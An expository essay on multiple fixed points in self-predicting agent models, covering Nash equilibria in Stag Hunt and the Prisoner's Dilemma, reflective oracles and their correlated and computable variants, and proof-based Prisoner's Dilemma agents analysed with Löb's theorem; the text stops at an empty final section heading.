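# Indeterminacy in Self-Referential Agent Models and Equilibrium Selection

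## Agents that predict themselves can have several consistent answers

A reflective agent model is a formal model in which an agent predicts its own behaviour, or the behaviour of other agents who are predicting it. Game theorists use such models for players who try to anticipate one another, and computer scientists use them for programs that reason about programs like themselves. In most of these models, the agents provably have at least one consistent set of predictions, meaning one that stays correct when they act on it. Such a set is called a fixed point. Often there are several fixed points, each describing different behaviour, so the model does not determine what the agents do. This is called indeterminacy, and a rule for choosing among the fixed points is called a selection rule.

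One agent is enough to produce it. Suppose that Anna forecasts every evening how likely she is to go running the next morning, and that the forecast affects her. Let x be her forecast, a probability between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the probability that she really runs after making forecast x. Her forecast is correct exactly when

x = f(x).

A square plot shows the solutions, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the true probability on the vertical axis. Forecast and truth agree only on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and each point where it meets the diagonal is a fixed point.

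Suppose first that confidence makes Anna lazy, with f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. The graph is a line that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and crosses the diagonal once, at 0.5. Only a forecast of 50% is correct. If she forecasts 70%, her probability of running is 38%.

Now suppose that confidence makes Anna more likely to run, with f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The graph is S-shaped, lying below the diagonal between 0 and 1/2 and above it between 1/2 and 1. It meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, so Anna's prediction is correct if she is sure she will stay in bed, sure she will run, or gives even odds. Knowing f exactly is therefore not enough to know whether to expect her to run.

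Anna could also be contrary, running for certain if her forecast is below one half and staying in bed for certain otherwise. The graph of f then jumps from the top of the square to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so no forecast is correct.

### Two programs playing Matching Pennies

Contrariness can arise simply because two agents have opposed interests. In Matching Pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are deterministic computer programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. Suppose each predicts the other perfectly. If the first program plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that too and plays tails, which contradicts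 the assumption that it plays heads. The same argument rules out tails.

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes, however fast the hardware. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) raises the same difficulty for AI agents that can read each other's code. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore's remark that a universal computer can predict its opponents perfectly, but cannot do so and take part in the game at the same time. The underlying problem is that the programs are searching for a pair of correct, definite predictions, and no such pair exists.

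Allowing probabilities removes the contradiction. If the second player chooses heads with probability q, the first player wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Heads is therefore better when q is above one half, tails is better when q is below it, and the two are equally good at exactly one half. The second player's preferences are reversed. If either player favours one side, the other does best by always playing the side that exploits this, which gives the player who favoured a side a reason to switch. The predictions are consistent only when both players choose heads with probability one half.

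The same solution works for the contrary Anna, provided she may do either thing when the forecast is exactly one half, and so may run half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues model her as a program that queries a reflective oracle about what it will output and then outputs the opposite. The program is consistent if it outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A reflective oracle answers queries about programs that consult the same oracle, and it randomises only in borderline cases such as this one.

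### What the existence theorems guarantee

In game theory, a pure strategy is a definite choice, such as heads, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives two readings of those probabilities. The player may be randomising on purpose, or the probabilities may express what another player believes about a choice that is in fact definite. The second reading suits agents that predict each other, because the mixed strategy is then the prediction itself.

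A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. It is strict if any player who deviated alone would lower their expected payoff. The equilibrium of Matching Pennies is not strict, because a player whose opponent plays heads with probability one half gets the same expected payoff from every strategy.

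In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one strategy profile counters another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other profile, and defines an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself. This definition has the form x = f(x), where f is the best-response rule, so proving that equilibria exist means proving that f has a fixed point.

Two theorems give conditions under which a consistent answer must exist. Brouwer's theorem concerns a continuous rule that sends every point of a region back into that region. If the region is bounded, includes its own edge and is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), the rule leaves at least one point where it is. This is nearly obvious in Anna's square, since an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. The contrary Anna has no such point only because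 her graph has a break.

Best responses can jump too. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best response switches from tails to heads as q passes one half, and at one half every mixture is a best response. *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) covers this case by letting the rule assign a set of points to each point. If each set is non-empty, closed and convex, and the graph of the rule is closed, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. In the picture, the graph may jump if a vertical line fills the gap, and the diagonal must cross that line if it doesn't meet the graph anywhere else.

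Every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash's one-page proof of 1950 applies Kakutani's theorem to best responses, while *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951) proves the result from Brouwer's theorem alone. The later proof defines an adjustment to any profile of mixed strategies. For each player, a pure strategy's gain is how much better it would do than the current mixture, or zero if it would do worse. The adjustment adds these gains to the current probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. It is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. Every mixture uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mixture as a whole, so that strategy's gain is zero. If any of the player's other gains were positive, the rescaling would shrink this strategy's probability and the profile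 would change. All gains in an unchanged profile are therefore zero, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the profile is an equilibrium.

None of these results determines how many consistent answers there are. The rule f(x) = x meets every condition of Brouwer's theorem, and under it every forecast is correct. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the number of equilibria hardly matters, because they all give the players the same expected payoffs. Nash noted in 1950 that this need not hold in other games, and in 1951 he called a game solvable only if the players can draw their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium. One of his examples, which he labels "unsolvable", fails this test. It has three equilibria, and its two players get 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not.

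### Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two small games illustrate most of the problem. Stag Hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but a passing hare tempts each of them to leave. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does, two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. With the payoffs chosen here, the two games differ only in what the players get when they make the same choice.

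| First player's choice, second player's choice | Stag Hunt payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag / cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare / cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Hare, stag / defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Hare, hare / defect, defect | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

To find the equilibria of Stag Hunt, let p be the probability that the other player hunts stag. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better when p is above 3/4 and hare is better when p is below it. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because neither would gain by switching alone, and so is both hunting hare. A player randomises only if the two options have equal expected payoffs, which happens when p is exactly 3/4. The other player is then randomising too, so the first player must also hunt stag with probability 3/4. This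 gives the third and last equilibrium. On Anna's square, the best response is a step that meets the diagonal at 0, 3/4 and 1, similar to the S but with square corners.

Both-stag is a strict equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone drops from 4 to 3. Both-hare is also strict, because a lone deviator drops from 3 to 0. The mixed equilibrium is not strict. Each player averages only 3, the same as from hunting hare, and in three hunts out of eight one player hunts stag alone. Van Damme reports that, for almost any choice of payoffs, a game with k pure-strategy equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total, so we would expect at least three here.

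Treating the other hunter's choice like the weather, as an uncertain fact with some probability, does not solve the problem. Bicchieri (2009) explains in *Rationality and Indeterminacy* that each party both predicts and chooses, so the probability has to come from inside the game. Suppose each hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 0.8. Stag then pays 3.2 on average, more than hare, so both hunt stag for certain, and 0.8 was wrong. If they start from 0.7, stag pays 2.8, less than hare, so both hunt hare, and 0.7 was wrong as well. Only 0, 3/4 and 1 can be correct, and more information about the game does not narrow the list.

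The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, because mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, at least when the players choose once and independently. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, and no Nash equilibrium can include a strategy that does worse than another in every case. The prediction is determinate, but both players would prefer mutual cooperation, so resolving indeterminacy and getting a good outcome are separate problems, and solving one need not solve the other.

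### Which equilibrium occurs, and which ought to

Whether a fixed point exists, which one occurs and which one ought to occur are separate questions that are easily confused. Existence is a mathematical question, which Nash settled for finite games. Which equilibrium occurs depends on the particular agents' history and what they expect of each other. Deciding which one ought to occur requires a standard of what is good, and the people who advise or build the agents are the ones who need that answer.

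Agents may not reach any equilibrium at all. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath 1998) describes a Stag Hunt in which a team's pay depends on its least diligent member. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone to work hard, while Sheila coasts because she expects everyone to coast. Each is playing their part in a different equilibrium, so Bruce's effort is wasted.

Economists have long used equilibrium selection both to predict and to advise, and the two uses have a common origin. Nash's early argument for his concept, which van Damme quotes, began from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique". If the players know the prediction and still have no reason to depart from it, it must be an equilibrium. Games with several equilibria cast doubt on the starting principle. Mailath objects that the argument presupposes a theory that makes a unique prediction for each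 game, when it is unclear whether such a theory exists. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to supply one, with a procedure that picks a single equilibrium in every game. Van Damme treats their work as part of the search for a theory that tells rational players what to do. Nash himself had earlier turned from theory to evidence for one of his unsolvable examples, reporting that "empirical tests" favoured one of the equilibria.

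Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that someone who only wants to predict agents outside their control would generally like to know all the equilibria, while someone who builds AI systems also has to get those systems to coordinate on a single good equilibrium. A proof that some rule picks the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag may be useful to the builder, but it is no evidence that two hunters who have never heard of the rule will hunt stag.

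Advice can become an accurate prediction if enough people follow it. Suppose both hunters know a theory that recommends hunting stag, and each is confident the other will follow it. Hunting stag is then each hunter's best response, so the theory correctly predicts what they do. A theory that recommended hunting hare would be correct for the same reason.

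## Reflective oracles allow every Nash equilibrium

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers queries about the programs that consult it. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced it to show that game theory can treat players as ordinary programs in a world made of programs, rather than as a special kind of object. The agents they built with it play Nash equilibria. Which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle, much as the two hunters' equilibrium depends on their shared theory, and for each equilibrium there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it.

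### What the oracle has to get right

The programs in this setting have two powers beyond ordinary computation. They can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and they can call the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is such a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. M must halt with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1. Roughly, the query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The answer 1 means yes and the answer 0 means no. An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

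- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. A full description of an oracle therefore consists of its probability of answering 1 to each query.

The conditions are circular because M may call O, in which case P(M = 1) depends on the answers that the conditions restrict. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this circular dependence. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues pair the list of answer probabilities with a list of every program's output probabilities, then apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to the pair. Like Nash's proof, theirs shows that at least one solution exists but not how many there are.

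A halting oracle, a better-known imaginary device, determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops. It would not help here because it cannot in general predict programs that call it. Reflective oracles can, but they are weaker at testing whether programs halt. Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single program can serve as a halting test with every reflective oracle, because the random answers in borderline cases remove too much information.

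### The liar and the truth-teller

A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique, so it can query the oracle about itself. The contrary program from the Matching Pennies discussion does this and returns the opposite of the answer:

L = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, then L returns 1 more than half the time, and the first condition requires x to be 1. If x is above 1/2, then L returns 1 less than half the time, and the second condition requires x to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2, where L's probability is exactly at the threshold and the oracle may answer at random. As Leike points out, every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin. L's output distribution is therefore fully determined, even though L looks like the most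 paradoxical program.

The trouble comes from its obliging twin, which returns the answer unchanged:

T = O(T, 1/2).

Now T returns 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the first condition requires x = 1, and if x is below 1/2, the second requires x = 0. Both are consistent. If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may give either answer or randomize, so a fair coin flip is also consistent. There are therefore three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, and nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle favors one over the others. The same contrast appears in philosophy between "this sentence is false", which can be neither true nor false without contradiction, and "this sentence is true", which can be either.

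The program T that returns O(T, p), with p strictly between 0 and 1, has the solutions 0, p and 1, so changing the threshold p moves only the middle solution. When p = 3/4, these solutions are the probabilities of hunting stag in the three equilibria of Stag Hunt. They match because two hunters who consult an oracle about each other form a truth-teller with two parts.

### An agent made from one oracle call

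Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. They first write a program E that simulates the agent's world twice, once with the agent's action set to 1 and once with it set to 0. Call the resulting utilities u₁ and u₀. E then returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

Averaged over everything random in the world, this exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent itself is a single query about E:

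A = O(E, 1/2).

A reflective oracle must return 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better. If the two actions tie, the agent may take either one or randomise. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on. Because E changes the agent's action and holds the rest of the world fixed, the agent follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause.

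The construction also avoids the endless regress of programs that simulate each other. When E simulates a world containing a second agent, it has to run that agent. But the second agent consists of a single oracle call, so it finishes immediately, as does every program that runs it.

In Stag Hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them in the required range. Two stag hunters get 1 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3/4 whatever the other does. Let action 1 be hunting stag, and let q be the probability that the other player hunts stag. If the other player hunts stag, E returns 1 with probability (1 − 3/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8. If the other player hunts hare, the probability is (0 − 3/4 + 1)/2 = 1/8. Overall,

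P(E = 1) = 5q/8 + (1 − q)/8 = (1 + 4q)/8.

This is above 1/2 when q is above 3/4, so the agent correctly hunts stag in that case and hare when q is below 3/4.

Now suppose both hunters are agents of this kind, with programs E₁ and E₂. The oracle's answers must match one of the three equilibria found earlier, so it answers 1 to each hunter's query with the same probability, which is 0, 3/4 or 1. When the probability is 3/4, each hunter's randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since the hunters flip no coins of their own when they choose.

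In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every reflective oracle must give the same answer. With the payoffs divided by 3 and cooperation as action 1, cooperating yields 1/3 less than defecting whatever the other player does. E therefore returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3 in either case, so the oracle answers 0 and both agents defect.

### Every equilibrium has an oracle

Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues gives the general result for any finite number of players with two actions each. The strategy profile in which player i takes action 1 with probability P(Aᵢ = 1) is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflectivity conditions on the players' queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2). A reflective oracle meets the conditions on all queries, so it always produces a Nash equilibrium.

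The other direction takes more work because an equilibrium gives answers to only n queries, while a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many. The remaining answers come from Theorem 2.1(ii), which guarantees that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and agrees with O on all other queries.

To get an oracle under which both hunters hunt stag, we fix the answer to both of their queries at 1 and let R contain every other query. The theorem supplies an oracle that keeps the two fixed answers and is reflective on R. We still have to check the fixed answers. E₁ consults the oracle only about E₂, and E₂ only about E₁, so the oracle's other answers can't affect them. Each hunter expects the other to hunt stag for certain, so E₁ and E₂ return 1 with probability 5/8, which is above 1/2, as the answer 1 requires. Fixing both answers at 0 also works,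 because E₁ and E₂ then return 1 with probability 1/8. If the oracle instead answers 1 to both queries with probability 3/4, both programs return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the conditions permit any answer.

An arbitrary pair of answers would fail this check. If we fixed both at 0.9, the theorem would still supply an oracle that was reflective on all the other queries. But E₁ and E₂ would return 1 with probability 0.575, so the conditions would require the oracle to answer 1 with certainty on both queries about the hunters, rather than with probability 0.9.

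Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) state the general principle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If the programs in a set make oracle calls only about one another, any reflective way of answering queries about them extends to a reflective oracle for all programs.

A reflective oracle need not be consistent from one game to the next. Queries concern source code, so adding a redundant line to the hunters' programs creates new queries, which the oracle can answer differently. Under the same oracle, the original hunters can hunt stag while their functionally identical copies hunt hare. The truth-teller also has infinitely many such copies. Each queries the oracle only about itself, so each can take any of its three solutions independently of the others. Ten copies allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and infinitely many copies allow uncountably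 many, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles.

Fallenstein and colleagues also turn queries into games. They take n queries whose programs call the oracle only about one another, at most B times each, and construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give reflective answers. The truth-teller alone gives a three-player game. The first player's mixed strategy represents the oracle's answer. That player gets 1/2 for choosing 0, and for choosing 1 gets 1 if the second player also chooses 1 and 0 otherwise. The second and third players play a variant of Matching Pennies, with payoffs that force the second to copy the first player's probabilities. The first player's equilibrium probabilities are again 0, 1/2 and 1. For finite collections like this, looking for a reflective oracle amounts to looking for a Nash equilibrium, so we should not expect a unique reflective oracle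 when the game has several equilibria.

### Why a shared oracle coordinates its users

The two hunters never communicate, but if they consult the same reflective oracle, they always play their parts in the same equilibrium. This can fail if they consult different oracles. Suppose the first hunter consults an oracle under which both hunt stag, and the second consults one under which both hunt hare. Both oracles are reflective, but each describes a world in which every program uses that oracle. The first hunter therefore goes after the stag alone and gets nothing.

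Wyeth and colleagues accurately describe a reflective oracle as something that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. Game theorists usually assume that players somehow arrive at the same equilibrium. In the new theory, players arrive at the same equilibrium because they consult the same oracle, but we have to assume that they do. Which equilibrium they reach depends on which oracle they consult, and the theory does not explain that choice either.

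Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is easier to justify for an agent that predicts only itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. In all these cases, something outside the theory, such as a shared upbringing, would have to explain why the parties have this oracle rather than another.

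Fallenstein and colleagues set out to derive Nash equilibrium from programs that reason about their surroundings, and their theorem achieves this. Because it covers every Nash equilibrium, it cannot single one out. Someone who wanted a particular outcome could choose an oracle that produces it, which is the idea behind cooperative oracles.

### Averaging two oracles

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, has pointed out that we cannot represent uncertainty about which reflective oracle a group of agents shares by averaging the candidates, because the set of reflective oracles is not convex. For example, if we average the answers of the stag oracle and the hare oracle equally, each hunter hunts stag with probability 1/2. That is below 3/4, so hunting hare is better, and a reflective oracle would have to answer 0. The averaged oracle is therefore not reflective.

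The failure occurs because the averaged oracle flips a separate coin for each query. Under either of the original oracles, the hunters always make the same choice. Under the averaged oracle, they choose differently half the time, so a hunter who goes after a stag is alone too often.

Taylor's correlated version of the reflective oracle fixes this by drawing all the answers together, so that answers to different queries can depend on each other. Conditional on the oracle's answer to (M, p), the probability that M returns 1 must be at least p if the answer is 1 and at most p if it is 0. An oracle that flips one coin to decide whether to give both hunters the answer 1 or both the answer 0 now meets this condition. Each hunter can infer from their own answer that the other received the same one.

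Agents who consult such an oracle play a correlated equilibrium, which is a different concept from Nash's. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution and tells each player only that player's own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case, in which the parts are independent. In Stag Hunt, let P(stag, hare) be the probability that the mediator recommends stag to the first player and hare to the second. The first player will follow both recommendations if

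P(stag, stag) ≥ 3 × P(stag, hare) and 3 × P(hare, hare) ≥ P(hare, stag).

The second player's conditions are the same with the roles exchanged. If two distributions satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, because each side of every inequality is a fixed multiple of a probability. The set of correlated equilibria is therefore convex, and so is the set of correlated reflective oracles.

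Because the set of solutions is now convex, Stag Hunt has infinitely many solutions instead of three. The coin-flipping oracle gives each hunter 3.5 on average, and a biased coin can give anything from 3 to 4. But convexity also makes it easier to define a unique choice. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, has exactly one maximum over the correlated equilibria of a finite game. At the maximum in Stag Hunt, both players hunt stag about 43% of the time, both hunt hare about 28% of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 29%. Each player then averages exactly 3, the same as from always hunting hare, so the rule selects a unique solution but gains the players nothing in this game.

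### Oracles that a computer can approximate

The 2015 existence proof is nonconstructive, so it gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike's thesis contains the first construction of a limit-computable reflective oracle, meaning that an ordinary program can print an endless series of guesses for each answer probability, and the guesses converge to the true value. However, we can't tell from the program's output how close the current guess is.

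Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs that choose among more than two outputs. Their algorithm numbers all queries and works in stages. At stage k it has provisional answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests them by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking for violations of the reflectivity conditions. If the answers pass, the algorithm looks for a finer set of answers to the first k + 1 queries that stays close to the current set. If no such set passes, it goes back and revises an earlier choice. The search can always continue because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. In the limit, the search settles on one oracle.

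The algorithm does select an equilibrium, but arbitrarily. Often several sets of answers pass, and it picks one of them without regard to the payoffs. Suppose the two hunters' queries come first in the list. If the search tries low values first, it settles on 0 for both and the hunters chase hares, but if it tries high values first, they hunt stag.

Limit-computability still makes the assumption of a shared oracle less far-fetched. Two programs that run the same search, trying the same list in the same order, approach the same oracle without being connected to a common device. But they must already share a convention for how to search, and at any finite time their answers may still be far from the final ones.

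The construction also leaves out most reflective oracles. There are uncountably many of them but only countably many algorithms, so most are not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues give another reason, which involves programs that may run forever. For such programs the conditions change slightly, so that the oracle must answer 0 when P(M = 0) > 1 − p. If M sometimes fails to halt, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the oracle in effect splits the missing probability between the two outputs in any proportion. If M never halts, the oracle can split the entire probability this way. An oracle can therefore encode any probability distribution over sequences, no matter how uncomputable, and remain reflective.

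Some predictions do not depend on the choice of reflective oracle. A program that always halts and never calls the oracle has the same output probabilities under every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for every distribution over sequences that an ordinary computer can approximate to any chosen precision, a single program produces that distribution whichever reflective oracle is used.

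### Predictors that consult themselves

Recent work uses similar devices for prediction in general. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor averages the forecasts of every program that could be generating a sequence of bits, giving simpler programs more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this average to include agents who use the predictor themselves. It defines an oracle that answers queries about the average's own forecasts, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p, and lets the programs call it. The paper calls a predictor that is consistent with its own oracle a reflective universal inductor.

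This design is more restrictive than the original reflective oracle in two ways. Each program must set a limit on its oracle calls for the next bit before making any of them. And when a program runs forever, the missing probability stays unassigned, so the oracle cannot distribute it freely. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one solution exists under these restrictions for any suitable weighting of the programs, but they leave open whether it is unique, even when the weighting and the encoding of queries are fixed.

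A small example suggests why the question is hard. Suppose a predictor gives 10% of its weight to a truth-teller, which outputs 1 if the predictor's own probability of a 1 is above one half and 0 if it is below. The other 90% goes to programs that output 1 with probability r regardless of the forecast. If r is 0.5, the predictor can consistently forecast 0.45, with the truth-teller outputting 0, or 0.55, with the truth-teller outputting 1, or exactly 0.5, with the truth-teller randomising. If r is 0.7, the candidate forecasts of 0.63 and 0.73 are both above one half, so the truth-teller must output 1 and only 0.73 is consistent. A truth-teller with little weight thus creates indeterminacy only when the other programs leave the forecast close to its threshold. A universal predictor includes truth-tellers for every rational threshold, along with liars that do the opposite, and it is not obvious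 which have the greater effect.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, returns to the original kind of oracle and studies what a predictor can learn with one. One test is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this repetition, but Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns it, along with any other computable rule that fixes some of the bits and leaves the rest open.

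The argument fixes a reflective oracle and defines both the predictor and its hypotheses relative to that oracle. Since the oracle is arbitrary, the guarantee holds for every reflective oracle, and a theory of learning can leave the choice open. Predictors built on different oracles may start with different forecasts, but their forecasts converge to the same correct ones on the bits that the rule determines. Two hunters who meet once have no long sequence to learn from, so their choice between stag and hare still depends on the oracle fixed at the start.

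## Agents that reason by proof, and the choice of which program to run

The truth-teller returned whatever the oracle answered, and three different answers were all accurate. If a program looks for a proof instead of consulting an oracle, only one answer is possible. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed agents that look for proofs.

The simplest of them, FairBot, reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers that can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

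When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection also seems consistent, with neither program finding a proof. Two consistent outcomes would put the programs in the same position as the stag hunters, but mutual defection is impossible because the proof exists.

### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □A for the sentence "PA proves A". This is a sentence about numbers, so PA can prove things about it. PA cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true, though we may trust that this is so. Löb's theorem of 1955 gives the exact limit: PA proves □C → C only if it already proves C.

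The theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry. He asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability, B ↔ □B, which are truth-tellers with "provable" in place of "true". PA proves □B → B, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → C. We can construct one by the same technique that gives a program its own source code. Suppose PA proves □C → C, and reason inside PA as follows:

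1. Assume □Ψ, so there is a proof of Ψ and therefore a proof of □Ψ → C.
2. PA can verify any proof that exists, so there is also a proof of □Ψ.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of C, so □C holds, and C follows from □C → C.
4. We have derived C from □Ψ, which establishes □Ψ → C. This is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
5. PA can verify that proof too, so it proves □Ψ, and with step 4 it proves C.

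For the two FairBots, let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their source code gives

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

If PA proves "A and B", then it proves each part, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so each FairBot finds the proof it was searching for.

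### Working out the outcome level by level

We can also find the outcome mechanically, using the semantics of provability logic, the logic of the □ operator. We mark each sentence true or false at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence □X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so □X is true there whatever X is. For sentences like A and B, the values eventually stop changing, and the final value is the sentence's actual truth value. PA proves such a sentence only if it is true at every level.

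At level 0, □A and □B are both true, so A and B are too. The only level below level 1 is level 0, where A and B are true, so □A and □B are true at level 1, and so are A and B. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so both programs cooperate.

The method also handles less cooperative pairs. DefectBot always defects. CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", comes from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. In the table, C is cooperation and D is defection, with the first program's action listed first.

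| Level | FairBot, FairBot | FairBot, DefectBot | CUPOD, CUPOD | FairBot, CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |

FairBot defects against DefectBot but cooperates with it at level 0, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects. Such a proof would require PA to prove its own consistency. FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof, it adds the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators.

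### When the solution is unique

In each column, the values at one level depend only on the values at lower levels, so they are uniquely determined. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, generalizes this. If every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) is inside a □, then there is a sentence B, not containing p, for which B ↔ F(B) is provable, and any other solution is provably equivalent to B. Substituting one FairBot's rule into the other's gives A ↔ □□A, which meets this condition.

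The condition fails for x ↔ x. The value of x at each level depends on its value at that same level, so "true" and "false" are both consistent at every level. If two agents each cooperate exactly when the other cooperates, rather than when they can prove that the other cooperates, their rules are A ↔ B and B ↔ A. These reduce to x ↔ x, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them.

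The liar also gets a definite answer. Here the liar is a program that searches for a proof that it will output 1, outputs 0 if it finds one, and otherwise outputs 1. Its rule is x ↔ ¬□x, which is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. The program therefore outputs 1, but PA cannot prove that it does. A reflective oracle, by contrast, has to answer the liar's query by flipping a fair coin.

The theorem shows that the rules alone determine the output. This is a stronger result than uniqueness, since any deterministic program that halts has only one output. Barasz and colleagues prove that agents of this kind treat each other the same way however their code is written. A redundant line of code makes no difference to FairBot, though it could change what the hunters did under a reflective oracle.

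The unique outcome can be a bad one, because none of the rules refers to payoffs. Two CUPODs defect on each other although CUPOD cooperates by default, and two hunters who each hunt stag unless they can prove that the other will hunt hare both end up hunting hare. Barasz and colleagues say that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the tie between the two outcomes. Löb's theorem supplies the proof that FairBot needs to cooperate and the proof that CUPOD needs to defect. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions can also reason their way into taking five dollars instead of ten, which is known as the five-and-ten problem.

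### Searches that have to stop

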